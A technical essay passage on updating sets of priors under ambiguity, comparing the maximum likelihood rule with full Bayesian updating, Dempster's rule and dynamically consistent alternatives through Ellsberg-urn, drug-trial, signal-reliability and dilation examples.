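v(A or (E but not F) | E) = [v(A or not-F) − v(not-E)] / [1 − v(not-E)].

The second update takes the difference between these two values and divides it by 1 minus the first. The term v(not-E) cancels, and so does the denominator, which leaves

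[v(A or not-F) − v(not-F)] / [1 − v(not-F)].

She would have obtained the same result by learning F in one step. The intermediate report does not affect the result, so the order of the reports makes no difference.

Because F is contained in E, the chain property ensures that some prior maximizes the probability of both events. When the decision maker discards priors after learning E, at least one prior that maximizes the probability of F therefore survives. The surviving priors that maximize the probability of F also yield every conditional distribution given F that the full set of such priors would have yielded.

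The earlier example of order dependence had no such prior. One of its two priors gave "a or b" its highest probability, the other gave "a, b or c" its highest probability, and no average of the two did both, so the set is not the core of a convex capacity.

The same problem arose with the repeated draws from Ellsberg's urn, which left the bettor with no beliefs. Let E be "the first ball is blue" and F "the first ball is blue and the second is green". If the draws are independent, E is most likely at b = 2/3, where green is impossible, while F has probability b(2/3 − b) and is most likely at b = 1/3. No prior in the set is best for both, even if the set includes averages. So the theorem doesn't cover a statistician who learns from independent draws which of several possible urns she faces, which is one of the most natural uses of the maximum likelihood method. She still has to keep the original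 set and reprocess all the data.

### A set outside the theorem

In Cheng's form, Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom for the pessimistic rule applies to a person who is indifferent between an act f and a sure amount x after learning E. Before learning E, she must have been indifferent between getting f if E occurs and getting x if E occurs, with the best consequence otherwise in both cases. This axiom characterises the maximum likelihood rule for cores of convex capacities, but it can fail for other sets.

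Cheng's example is the triangle of priors on three states used earlier to illustrate extreme points. The first corner divides the probability equally between states 1 and 3, the second between states 2 and 3, and the third among all three. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. The act f yields 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and the event E is "state 1 or 2". The maximum likelihood rule keeps only the third corner, which gives E probability 2/3, so it values f at 1/2.

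If both acts are completed with utility 1 in state 3, f yields (1, 0, 1) and has expected utilities 1, 1/2 and 2/3 at the three corners, so its maxmin value is 1/2. The sure amount yields (1/2, 1/2, 1) and has expected utilities 3/4, 3/4 and 2/3, so its maxmin value is 2/3. She is therefore not indifferent beforehand, and the axiom fails.

The set fails the chain test, so it is not a core. State 1 has its highest probability, 1/2, at the first corner, but "state 1 or 2" has its highest probability only at the third. The set's lower probabilities form a convex capacity, but that capacity's core is larger than the triangle. For example, it includes (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), which is not a weighted average of the three corners.

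Dempster's rule, applied to these lower probabilities, gives a different answer from the maximum likelihood rule. The lower probability is 1/3 for state 3 and 1/2 for "state 1 or 3", so the formula gives state 1 a value of (1/2 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 1/4. The pessimistic rule, which completes acts with the best consequence, agrees with the formula, because a sure 1/4 completed with 1 is worth 1/2, the same as the completed f. Gilboa and Schmeidler's two approaches therefore disagree in this example, since f is worth 1/4 under the pessimistic rule and 1/2 when only the most likely priors are kept.

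### Sufficiently good consequences

Cheng traced the failure to the prize outside E, which is not good enough. With utility 1 in state 3, the completed f does worst at the second corner, where state 1 is impossible. There, f loses more inside E than it gains from state 3 being likelier. If utility has no upper limit, we can raise the prize.

| Utility in state 3 | Value of completed f | Value of completed sure 1/2 |
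|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1.5 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5/3 | 5/3 |

When the prize is at least 2, the third corner is a worst case for both completed acts, and the values agree. If f yielded 2 instead of 1 in state 1, the prize would have to be at least 4.

In general, let q be the most likely prior under which f does worst. Another extreme point p stops being a worse case than q once the utility outside E is at least

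[expected utility of f inside E under q − the same under p] / [q(E) − p(E)],

where the part of the act outside E counts as zero. In the example this is (1/3 − 0)/(2/3 − 1/2) = 2. The numerator measures how much worse p is for f inside E, and the denominator how much less likely p makes E. If C has finitely many extreme points, there are finitely many such bounds, so some finite consequence exceeds them all. Cheng calls any such consequence sufficiently good for f and E. If a rival prior is almost as likely as q, the denominator is small, and the required prize can be enormous.

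Cheng defines the threshold by choices, so that finding it doesn't require knowing the priors. Mixing two acts can provide a hedge, as the coin toss between the bets on blue and green did, but not if the acts share a worst case. Cheng mixes the completed f with an act that is constant on E and yields something better outside it. The worst cases of this second act are always the most likely priors. If no such mixture ever gives a hedging benefit, the completed f also has a worst case among the most likely priors, and the consequence is sufficiently good.

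Cheng's axiom replaces the best consequence in Gilboa and Schmeidler's with a sufficiently good one. If a person is indifferent between f and x after learning E, she must have been indifferent between them beforehand when both were changed to give this good consequence outside E. Cheng proves that maxmin preferences follow the maximum likelihood rule exactly when this holds for every event that has positive probability under every prior. This was the first axiomatic characterisation of the rule for maxmin preferences in general, nearly thirty years after the rule appeared in print.

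To prove one direction, let m be the highest likelihood of E and c the utility of a sufficiently good consequence. If f is worth x after E under the maximum likelihood rule, the completed f and the completed x are both worth m · x + (1 − m) · c beforehand. For the other direction, suppose that the decision maker's updated set differs from the one the rule prescribes. By a separation theorem, some act has different values under the two sets. Once completed, that act and the corresponding sure amount no longer have the same value.

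This version assumes, for convenience only, that utility has no upper limit and that C has finitely many extreme points. If utility has an upper limit, there may be no prize good enough, but one can scale down the act instead. In the triangle example, halving f to (1/2, 0) and x to 1/4 makes both completed acts worth 1/2 with a prize of 1 in state 3. If C has infinitely many extreme points, there may be no finite threshold, and Cheng requires only that the two completed acts become arbitrarily close in value as the prize grows.

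### The axiom beside Pires's

Pires's axiom has the same form as Cheng's, but it completes f with x itself, the amount that f is worth after E. The formula for completed acts explains why this leads to full Bayesian updating. With c = x, the completed f has the expected utility

x + p(E) · (F(p) − x)

under each prior, and the axiom requires the lowest of these to equal x. This happens exactly when F(p) is never below x and equals x for some prior, which means that x is the lowest conditional expected utility over the whole set. The likelihood only multiplies a difference, and it can't change whether that difference is positive, negative or zero. So likelihoods play no part, provided that they are all above zero. In the triangle, the second corner makes state 1 impossible, so f is worth 0 after E. Completing f with 0 gives the act (1, 0, 0), whose lowest expected utility is indeed 0.

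Full Bayesian updating is not one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rules with a fixed h, because the consequence that Pires fills in varies with the act. Pires takes the earlier and later preferences as given and asks how they must fit together, rather than deriving the later ones from the earlier. One can use the equation behind the axiom to find a lower bound on a conditional expectation, by finding the x at which the lowest expected utility of the completed act is x. Statisticians who work with sets of priors use the same technique, which replaces a minimum over ratios with a series of simpler minimisations.

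Both axioms weaken dynamic consistency by requiring earlier and later choices to agree only for acts completed in a particular way. They differ in how easily someone could accept them before knowing which rule they imply. Pires's seems natural because if f is as good as x given E, then an act that gives f on E and x otherwise should be as good as x. Pires cautions that a maxmin decision maker is indifferent for a different reason, namely that the priors' relative weights on the states in E are the same in both evaluations. Even so, a person might want the coherence the axiom describes.

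It's harder to see why anyone would want her choices to agree when the prize outside E is very large but accept disagreement when it is moderate. The threshold is the point at which likelihood outweighs everything else. Someone who already wants to discard less likely priors will like the axiom, but it gives others little reason to discard them. The axiom is valuable because it makes the rule precise in terms of choices and shows that the best-consequence axiom was correct only where the best consequence is good enough.

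### The rule as empirical Bayes

The maximum likelihood rule also has a different kind of support, from statistics. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng compare Dempster's rule with full Bayesian updating and the optimistic rule, which they call the geometric rule. In their comment on that paper, Augustin and Schollmeyer point out that the maximum likelihood rule can be seen as a form of empirical Bayes, in which a statistician uses the data to choose a prior and then updates that prior on the same data.

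A statistician has a family C of prior distributions for an unknown parameter, such as a drug's success rate. Each prior implies a probability for the observed sample E, obtained by averaging the sample's probability over the parameter's possible values. Type II maximum likelihood, which I. J. Good first suggested, selects the prior that gives E the highest probability and conditions it on E by Bayes' rule. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applied to C and E.

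Suppose the success rate is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the priors give the higher rate any probability w from 0.4 to 0.6. One patient recovers. The probability of this observation is 0.2(1 − w) + 0.8w, which reaches its maximum of 0.56 at w = 0.6. Updating this prior gives the higher rate a probability of 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. Full Bayesian updating would allow any probability from 0.73 to 0.86.

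This calculation uses the recovery twice, first to move w to the top of its range and then to raise the probability further through Bayes' rule. Augustin and Schollmeyer describe such a strong revision as a kind of overfitting. When many similar problems share one prior, as when a statistician studies dozens of drugs together, the data from all of them can support the choice of prior, and each drug's own results add little. A person who updates on a single event has only that event to support the choice.

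## Conflict with earlier plans

The axioms behind the two main rules require earlier and later choices to agree only when the payoff outside the event takes a suitable value. With other payoffs, a person who follows either rule may abandon a plan when the event she planned for occurs.

### Two plans for one urn

Suppose a bettor on Ellsberg's urn will hear whether the ball is green. If it is not, she chooses between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on blue. If it is green, she receives a fixed sum, whichever bet she would have chosen. Suppose also that her utility is linear in money, so we can state the value of a bet in dollars.

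If green pays nothing, the two possible plans amount to tickets on red and on blue. If green pays $100, they amount to tickets on "red or green" and on "blue or green". These are Ellsberg's two comparisons, so she plans to bet on red in the first case and on blue in the second.

| Green pays | Plan before the report | Maximum likelihood rule after "not green" | Full Bayesian updating after "not green" |
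|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | red ($33.33 against $0) | blue ($66.67 against $33.33) | red ($33.33 against $0) |
| $100 | blue ($66.67 against $33.33) | blue ($66.67 against $33.33) | red ($33.33 against $0) |

Once she hears "not green", she can no longer receive the payoff on green, and neither rule depends on it. Each rule therefore leads her to make the same bet in both rows, which goes against one of her two plans. A bettor who foresaw either failure would pay up to $33.33 beforehand to be bound to her plan, the same amount in each case.

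She plans to choose red if green pays less than $50 and blue if it pays more. Full Bayesian updating is consistent with the first plan, and the maximum likelihood rule with the second. More generally, the maximum likelihood rule is consistent with a plan if the common payoff outside the event is sufficiently good in Cheng's sense. Full Bayesian updating is consistent with a plan to take the better of two options if the common payoff lies between the values it assigns to the options after the event.

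The conflict also arises when the set of priors excludes extremes such as an urn without blue balls. Hanany and Klibanoff give an example with the same structure, using an urn of 120 balls. Translated into the colours of Ellsberg's urn, 40 balls are red, between 30 and 50 are blue and the rest are green. Once the drawn ball is known not to be green, full Bayesian updating values a unit bet on red at 4/9 and one on blue at 3/7. The maximum likelihood rule values them at 4/9 and 5/9, so each rule again breaks one plan.

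### The general conflict

Dynamic consistency, in Hanany and Klibanoff's version, requires that an act that was the best available before E occurred still be at least as good, after E, as every available act with the same payoffs outside E. The comparison excludes acts with different payoffs outside E because preferring one of them after E does not by itself show inconsistency. For example, someone who spreads a fixed budget over bets on several events will always wish, once one of them has occurred, that she had bet everything on it.

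Consequentialism, as Cheng states it, has two parts. After a person learns E, payoffs outside E are irrelevant, and her new preferences depend only on her old preferences and E, not on the menu of options.

Suppose two acts differ only inside E, and a person prefers the first when both pay one amount outside E but the second when both pay another amount there. After she learns that E occurred, dynamic consistency requires her to choose the first act in the first case and the second in the other. Consequentialism requires the same choice in both cases, because they differ only in payoffs outside E, which are no longer possible. She can satisfy both principles for every event only if her ranking of two acts never depends on what they pay where they agree. This condition is Savage's sure-thing principle, and Ellsberg's choices violate it. So no update rule for maxmin preferences that show Ellsberg's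 pattern can satisfy both principles for all events.

With only two bets to choose from, indifference after the report would avoid the conflict. If the bettor kept only the prior with 30 blue and 30 green balls, she would then value red and blue at $50 each, and could carry out either plan without choosing anything she thought worse. Hanany and Klibanoff rule out this solution by adding a third option. In Ellsberg's urn, it could pay $60 if the ball is red or blue, and the same as the other two bets if it is green. Before the report, this option is worth $20 if green pays nothing and $60 if green pays $100, so her plans stay the same. After the report it is worth $60, so she would abandon her plan and choose it.

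She can now carry out both plans after the report only if she values the bet on red at $60 or more in the first case and the bet on blue at $60 or more in the second. No single set of priors allows this, because the lowest probabilities of two mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1. With the third option on the menu, she breaks both plans under full Bayesian updating, because she values that option at $60 and neither bet above $33.33. Under the maximum likelihood rule, she still breaks only the first.

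The disagreement is over whether a payoff that can no longer occur should affect a choice. The bettor planned to bet on blue because exactly 60 balls are blue or green, so the prize on green protected her against an urn with few blue balls. A consequentialist will reply that the report has removed this protection, and with it her reason for betting on blue. Hanany and Klibanoff side with the economist Mark Machina, who argued in 1989 that someone whose preferences are not separable across events should not start to treat them as separable after learning that one of the events has occurred. On this view, she judged the plan as a whole, and the prize on green was part of what made it good. This argument has some force if she really did make a plan, but less if the report and the bets came as a surprise.

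### Updating that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up the second part of consequentialism. Under their rules, which priors a person keeps depends on the act she chose beforehand as well as on her options.

If green pays nothing, the largest set that supports the plan to bet on red contains every prior with at most 30 blue balls. Adding a prior with more blue balls would make the bet on red worth less than $50, and the bettor would rather toss a fair coin to choose between the two bets, which is worth $50 under every prior. If green pays $100, the largest set that supports the plan to bet on blue contains every prior with at least 30 blue balls. The two sets share only the prior with equal numbers of blue and green balls. Once the $60 option is added, they no longer overlap, because the bettor must keep only priors with at most 20 blue balls in the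 first case and at least 45 in the second.

A set of priors that preserves the person's earlier plan when conditioned on E always exists if every prior gives E a positive probability and she can also choose mixtures of her options. By the minimax theorem, her best maxmin choice also maximises expected utility under some single prior in C. An expected utility maximiser with that prior carries out her plans by conditioning, so she can keep that prior alone. This minimal solution would make her an ordinary expected utility maximiser after any report. Hanany and Klibanoff also identify the rule that stays as close as possible to conditioning every prior while still respecting the plan. They found that many maxmin preferences have no update rule that satisfies stronger versions of dynamic consistency, including those in the earlier literature.

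The drawback is that two bettors with the same priors, the same report and the same two bets can choose differently, because green would have paid them different sums. This is odd as an account of belief. The bettor who planned to bet on red discards the urns with more than 30 blue balls, although those are the urns that made the report "not green" most probable. She keeps the priors that support her earlier decision, regardless of how well they fit the evidence. The updated set is therefore better understood as a way to carry out her plan than as her opinion about the urn.

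The rules also require her to remember the whole menu. If someone offers her a new bet after the report, dynamic consistency does not constrain her, and she values the bet using priors selected to suit different options. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff extended the approach to other models of choice under unknown odds, including one that attaches weights to the priors instead of looking only at the worst. For that model they found a simple rule that changes the weights differently from Bayes' rule, and proved that it is the only dynamically consistent rule in a large class.

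### Rectangular sets

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead kept both principles and full Bayesian updating, but restricted the set of priors and the events that a person might learn. Under their condition, called rectangularity, the maximum likelihood rule agrees with full Bayesian updating.

The condition works because it lets the worst case be found in steps. If a person will learn whether E has occurred, and the probability m of E varies independently of the conditional probabilities, the value of an act f beforehand is

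V(f) = min over m of [m · V(f | E) + (1 − m) · V(f | not-E)].

If one act is better than another after E, and the two pay the same otherwise, the first can then never be worse beforehand. So the decision maker can find the best option at the last step and work backwards. The same holds if she follows the maximum likelihood rule.

Ellsberg's set C is not rectangular for the report about green. The probability of "not green" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not green", but they can't vary independently because both depend on the number of blue balls. When "not green" is certain, for example, the conditional probability of red is exactly 1/3. To make the set rectangular, we have to add every other combination of the two probabilities. The probability of red then ranges from 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to 1, although the bettor knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red.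 The value of a ticket on red falls from $33.33 to $11.11, and the value of one on "blue or green" falls from $66.67 to nothing.

She now plans to bet on red whatever green pays, and after the report she does so. Her plans and choices agree because the enlarged set no longer produces Ellsberg's pattern, but she gave up the one fact she knew about the urn to get this consistency.

The enlarged set also suits only one sequence of information. Suppose she were to hear whether the ball is blue instead. In the enlarged set, blue can have a probability of 2/3 only if green has probability 0, and "not blue" then makes red certain. If blue has probability 0, "not blue" leaves red with any probability from 1/3 to 1. The probability of red given "not blue" again depends on the probability of blue, so she would need a different set. Rectangularity is natural when each stage of the uncertainty has its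 own source, such as a draw from a new urn each day, but artificial when all the reports concern one ball.

Rectangularity can be impossible to satisfy in games. By Kuhn's theorem, a player who remembers everything can randomise once, over complete plans, or separately at each move, with the same effect. According to *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014), rectangular sets recover a version of this result for players with maxmin preferences if everyone sees all earlier moves. But the note gives an example where no suitable rectangular sets exist if any two players must hold the same ambiguous beliefs about a third and each player's beliefs about different opponents must be independent.

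### Anticipating one's later choices

A person may also accept that she will break some plans and take this into account from the start. Under consistent planning, which the economist Robert Strotz proposed in the 1950s for people whose tastes change, she works out what she will choose after each report and then picks the best plan among those she would carry out.

*Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, an experimental study, sorts people who depart from expected utility into resolute, naive and sophisticated types. To see how they differ, suppose that green pays $100 in the urn example and that, before any report, the bettor may take a sure $40 instead of playing. She updates every prior. If she is naive, she values the game at $66.67, the value of her plan to bet on blue, and declines the $40. After "not green" she switches to red, so she ends up with a bet on "red or green", which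 she valued at $33.33 from the start. If she is sophisticated, she foresees the switch and takes the $40. If she is resolute, she plays and bets on blue as planned, which is also the choice under Hanany and Klibanoff's rules.

Consistent planning lets her keep consequentialism, a set of priors of any shape and any update rule, including maximum likelihood, but it gives her lower values than she could have secured by committing herself. She may also pay to avoid information. Without the report, the sophisticated bettor would bet on blue, with a value of $66.67. With it she expects to end up with $33.33, so she would pay up to the difference not to hear whether the ball is green. An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to pay to avoid information in a decision of this kind.

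### When uncertainty resolves

The plans also stop conflicting if the person uses a different method for bets that resolve in steps. She keeps Ellsberg's set C for any bet settled at once. If a report will come first, she values what she would hold after each possible report, then weights those values by the worst probabilities for the reports. This is the stepwise formula for rectangular sets, applied to a set that is not rectangular. She can show Ellsberg's pattern in bets settled at once and still choose consistently as reports arrive.

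But the same ticket now has different values depending on when she hears about the ball. A ticket on "blue or green", which wins with 60 of the 90 balls, is worth $66.67 if she sees the ball straight away. If she first hears whether the ball is green and updates every prior, the ticket is worth nothing after "not green" and $100 after "green". In the worst case, the probability of "not green" is 1, so the ticket is worth nothing before the report. Yet the report makes no practical difference to her, because she has no decision to make between hearing it and learning the result.

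The maximum likelihood rule does better with this ticket, which keeps its value of $66.67 because blue is worth that much after "not green", but it distorts the values of others. A ticket on red falls from $33.33 to $11.11, since it is worth $33.33 after "not green" and that report has a worst-case probability of 1/3. A ticket on blue rises from nothing to $22.22. It's hard to believe that a dislike of suspense or a preference for hearing everything at once, though either might be reasonable, would account for differences this large.

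### The update rule in infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, keeps plans intact in another way. Diffractor (a pseudonym) and Vanessa Kosoy set it out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). It is meant for agents, including artificial ones, whose surroundings are too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. Each hypothesis is therefore a set of distributions, and the agent maximises its worst-case expected utility. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy credited Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent update rule, which they had described in terms of orderings of policies. She was referring to their rules that fill in a fixed act outside the event, not to the maximum likelihood rule.

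An example from the *Introduction* shows the difference. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, the reward is 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, the reward after tails is 0.5 whatever the agent says, while after heads it is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Suppose the agent will say "tails" after tails. If it also says "tails" after heads, its expected rewards in the two environments are 0.5 and 0.75. If it says "heads" after heads, they are 1 and 0.25. The minimum is 0.5 for the first plan and 0.25 for the second, so the better plan is to say "tails" in both cases.

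Both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so the maximum likelihood rule discards neither and gives the same result as full Bayesian updating. Either answer to heads has a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent. Diffractor and Kosoy's rule instead adds to each environment the expected reward from the branch that did not occur, 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. It also does not rescale the probabilities in the observed branch to sum to 1. The worst-case totals are then the same as before the toss, so the agent says "tails".

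In the urn, this means keeping every prior together with the expected payoff from green under it. If green pays $100, that payoff is a constant of 100 · (2/3 − b) dollars for a prior that gives blue probability b. Adding the constant to the expected payoff of a $100 bet on blue gives $66.67 under every prior, while adding it to that of a $100 bet on red gives a worst case of $33.33, so the bettor bets on blue. If green pays nothing, the constants are zero and she bets on red. Like Hanany and Klibanoff's bettor, she gives up consequentialism, but she keeps all her priors and has to remember the expected payoff under each from the event that did not happen.

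## Where the rule learns too much, too little or too abruptly

One objection to the maximum likelihood rule is that it can lead people to make choices that break their plans. Other objections concern the beliefs it produces, and these apply even to someone who never makes plans.

### Complete ignorance about a drug

Hill describes a venture capitalist considering a drug based on an untested technology. She assumes that each patient recovers independently with the same probability θ, but she has no idea what θ is, so her set of priors contains every probability distribution over values of θ from 0 to 1. Before any trials, the probability that a given patient will recover can be anything from 0 to 1, so under the maxmin rule she would pay nothing for a ticket worth $1 if that patient recovers.

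Suppose that 75 of the first 100 patients recover. If the rate is θ, the record of these trials has probability

θ⁷⁵ · (1 − θ)²⁵,

which is highest at θ = 0.75. As with the nine draws from Ellsberg's urn, the maximum likelihood rule keeps only the prior that is certain of the best-fitting rate, and the probability that the next patient will recover becomes exactly 0.75.

The size of the sample makes no difference. Three recoveries among four patients, or 750,000 among a million, also lead to exactly 0.75. After a single patient who recovers, the likelihood is θ, which is highest at θ = 1, so the venture capitalist becomes certain that the next patient will recover too. The ticket was worth nothing to her before that trial, but she now values it at a full dollar and prefers it to a ticket that wins with 99 of the 100 balls in an urn she has inspected.

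Full Bayesian updating instead learns too little, as it did after those nine draws. A mixed record of recoveries and failures never excludes a prior that is certain of some rate strictly between 0 and 1. After 75 recoveries in 100 trials, or 750,000 in a million, the probability for the next patient can still be anything between 0 and 1, and the ticket is still worth nothing. Excluding the priors that are certain of one rate would not help, because others are arbitrarily close to certain. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng show that neither full Bayesian updating nor the optimistic rule can learn from a completely uninformed starting point, however strong the data.

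According to Hill, Gilboa himself described both full Bayesian updating and maximum likelihood as extreme in a 2013 paper with Massimo Marinacci. The two rules are the ends of a range of rules that discard priors whose likelihood falls below a cut-off. A cut-off of zero gives full Bayesian updating, and the highest cut-off that leaves any priors gives maximum likelihood. Hill says that a full Bayesian accepts only the conclusions that the data support with the greatest confidence, while a follower of maximum likelihood accepts every conclusion with any support in the data, however weak. Most investors would want something in between. Hill thinks that 75 recoveries in 100 trials justify high confidence that the next patient's chance of recovery is at least 0.25, but less confidence that it is at least 0.60.

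The maximum likelihood rule gives 0.75, the figure any statistician would report. But the statistician would also report a margin of error, roughly 0.08 either way for 100 patients and far more for four. The rule drops this margin, which matters most to someone who judges bets by their worst case.

Defenders of full Bayesian updating have a better reply, that the problem is a set containing priors that evidence cannot change. Suppose instead that each prior carried only as much weight as two imaginary earlier patients, who might have recovered in any proportion. After 75 recoveries in 100 trials, the probability that the next patient recovers would lie between 75/102 and 77/102, or about 0.74 and 0.75. Full Bayesian updating then learns from the trials, though complete ignorance gives no reason to choose two patients rather than twenty. The same restriction does not fix the maximum likelihood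 rule. After one recovery, the rule keeps only the prior that gave that recovery the highest probability, which is the one under which both imaginary patients recovered, and this prior makes the next recovery certain.

### A signal of unknown reliability

A very small change in a known probability can also reverse the rule's conclusion. For example, a coin lands heads with a known probability q, and a device then signals "heads" or "tails". The signal is correct with probability r, whichever way the coin fell, but r is unknown and may be anything from 0 to 1. Cheng analyses a similar case, in which r can be either of two values or any mixture of them.

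The device signals "heads" if the coin shows heads and the signal is correct, or if the coin shows tails and the signal is wrong. The likelihood of this signal is therefore

q · r + (1 − q) · (1 − r) = (1 − q) + r · (2q − 1),

and the probability of heads after it is q · r divided by this likelihood. If q is above 1/2, the likelihood rises with r, so the maximum likelihood rule keeps only r = 1. The device is then always right, and heads is certain. If q is below 1/2, the likelihood falls as r rises, so only r = 0 survives. The device is then always wrong, and heads is impossible. At q = 1/2 the term with r vanishes, every reliability has the same likelihood, and the rule keeps them all. The probability of heads is then r, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

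| Chance of heads, q | Likelihood of the "heads" signal, from r = 0 to r = 1 | Reliability kept | Heads under maximum likelihood | Heads under full Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | falls from 0.501 to 0.499 | r = 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 throughout | every r | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.501 | rises from 0.499 to 0.501 | r = 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

The jump arises because the rule keeps only the priors with the highest likelihood, however small their lead. At q = 0.501, the signal is only 0.4 percent more probable if the device is perfect than if it is always wrong, yet the bettor discards every other reliability, including 0.999. As q falls, the lead shrinks to zero at 1/2, and below 1/2 the always-wrong device has the highest likelihood. At 1/2 the two extremes tie, and the rule keeps both and every reliability between them, so the range of answers there includes the answers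 for q just above and just below 1/2.

The jump also occurs when the device's reliability is partly known. Suppose the reliability is known to lie between 0.5 and 0.9, so that the device is never worse than a guess. After the signal for heads, the maximum likelihood rule gives heads a probability of 0.49 if q = 0.49, and 0.90 if q = 0.51. Under full Bayesian updating, the range runs from 0.49 to 0.90 in the first case and from 0.51 to 0.90 in the second, so the value of a bet on heads hardly changes.

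The bettor still has a problem if she admits that she does not know q exactly. Suppose she thinks it lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and again knows nothing about r. Only two combinations give the signal its highest likelihood, 0.501: a perfect device with q = 0.501 and a perverse device with q = 0.499. She keeps these two, and once she allows averages of them, heads can have any probability from 0 to 1, so a doubt about the third decimal place of q has replaced her certainty with complete ignorance.

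Exact ties are rare, and any method that picks the best candidate must switch when a different one becomes best. Statisticians accept that an estimate may jump when the likelihood has two peaks of nearly equal height. But a careful statistician would report both peaks, whereas the rule makes the bettor certain of one.

The "tails" signal leads to a problem unrelated to ties. Its likelihood is q − r · (2q − 1), which is highest at r = 0 for any q above 1/2. The bettor concludes that the device is always wrong and that the coin shows heads. So even if q is 0.501, she knows beforehand that she will be certain of heads after either signal. This exposes her to the betting loss that full Bayesian updating rules out. If she sells a ticket on heads for 51 cents before the signal and buys it back for 99 cents afterwards, she loses 48 cents however the coin and the device behave.

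*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* finds the same trouble in a well-known puzzle about three prisoners. One of them, chosen at random, will receive parole, and the other two will die. Prisoner A persuades the guard to name another prisoner who will die. If A is to be paroled, the guard can name either B or C, and he names B with an unknown probability d. The guard therefore names B with overall probability (1 + d)/3, and A's chance of parole after hearing this is d/(1 + d). The maximum likelihood rule selects d = 1, which raises A's chance from 1/3 to 1/2. If the guard names C instead, the rule selects d = 0, and A's chance again rises to 1/2. Under full Bayesian updating, A's chance ranges from 0 to 1/2 after either answer.

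Gong and Meng attribute the result under Dempster's rule, which agrees with maximum likelihood here, to a logical fallacy, because A's two possible conclusions require contradictory assumptions, that the guard always names B and that he always names C. A will hear only one name, so he never holds both beliefs at once, but this doesn't fully resolve the problem. He can work out in advance that either name will raise his hopes equally, so he should be able to raise them without asking. If he shouldn't do that, he has no reason to raise them after hearing a name.

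### Dilation and the claim that maximum likelihood prevents it

When q is exactly 1/2, the bettor knows the chance of heads before the signal but nothing about it afterwards. The same happens if the device signals "tails", since the probability of heads is then 1 − r. Statisticians and philosophers call this dilation, meaning that an event's range of probabilities widens whichever signal arrives. All the priors give the signal the same likelihood here, so the maximum likelihood rule keeps them all and dilates the event exactly as full Bayesian updating does.

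*Constriction for sets of probabilities* gives an example without any device. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the tosses may depend on each other in an unknown way. Each toss has probability 1/2 of heads, but the probability p that both land heads can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The probability of heads on the second toss is 2p after heads on the first and 1 − 2p after tails, and both range from 0 to 1. Every prior assigns the same probabilities to the first toss, so the maximum likelihood rule again discards nothing.

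Both examples seem to contradict a result in economics. Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, study markets in which traders hold sets of priors and update them as news arrives. Dilation can make previously settled prices uncertain, and trade can then lead to inefficient outcomes. Beissner and Zierhut prove that maximum likelihood is the only rule consistent with Bayes' law that prevents new information from creating new ambiguity.

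Their condition, ambiguity containment, divides the states into cells. The person knows each cell's probability exactly, and how a prior divides the probability within one cell doesn't restrict how it divides the probability within the others. When an event eliminates some states, each cell should lose only the smallest probability that any prior placed on its eliminated states. The cells' updated probabilities must therefore be proportional to the highest probabilities that their surviving parts could have had before the update.

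To apply this requirement to the signal, suppose that the device's reliability when the coin shows heads is unrelated to its reliability when the coin shows tails. Heads and tails are now separate cells. The highest possible probability of heads together with a "heads" signal is q, and that of tails together with a "heads" signal is 1 − q, so heads must still have probability q after the signal. The maximum likelihood rule gives this answer because it keeps only the prior under which the device signals "heads" whatever the coin shows. Full Bayesian updating gives the range from 0 to 1. Beissner and Zierhut's example has this structure with q = 1/2.

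If one reliability r applies to both sides of the coin, r divides the probability in both cells, so they are no longer separate and the only permissible cell is the whole set of states. Beissner and Zierhut state their proposition for sets with more than one cell, and note that with a single cell every rule that follows Bayes' law trivially satisfies the condition. A known chance of 1/2 can therefore dilate to the full range without violating containment. The two dependent tosses are a similar case.

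The word "only" also needs a qualification. Containment fixes the relative probabilities of the cells, but not how much ambiguity remains inside them. In Ellsberg's urn the cells are "red" and "blue or green". Suppose a rule follows maximum likelihood except after "not red", when it keeps only the prior with equal numbers of blue and green balls. This rule obeys Bayes' law and satisfies containment as Beissner and Zierhut define it, yet it differs from the maximum likelihood rule, which would keep every prior. If the ambiguity falls into separate cells, any rule that satisfies containment must still give the cells the same relative probabilities as maximum likelihood does, so known odds between cells do not become unknown.

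Outside that case, the rule can cause dilation even for sets where it coincides with Dempster's rule. Suppose a person spreads 80 percent of her probability evenly over the four results of two coin tosses and doesn't know how to assign the other 20 percent. Her probability of heads on the first toss is then between 0.4 and 0.6. Seeing the second toss widens this range to between 1/3 and 2/3, whichever way the coin falls. Gong and Meng proved that when an experiment with two outcomes dilates an event under Dempster's rule, it narrows the range of the same event under the optimistic rule. In this example, the optimistic rule gives exactly 1/2.

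When the maximum likelihood rule avoids dilation, it may do so by assuming a strange connection between events. In an example that Gong and Meng take from the statistician Andrew Gelman, a great boxer is to fight a great wrestler, and someone tosses a fair coin. Nobody has any idea who will win. A witness then reports that the coin landed heads if the boxer won and tails if the wrestler won. Dempster's rule leaves the coin at 1/2 and sets the boxer's chance at exactly 1/2, although it could previously have been anything from 0 to 1. If the witness had reported the reverse, the boxer's chance would also have become 1/2. Gong and Meng call this contraction and find it as troubling as dilation. If either report would rule out the same probabilities, the person could have ruled them out without hearing a report.

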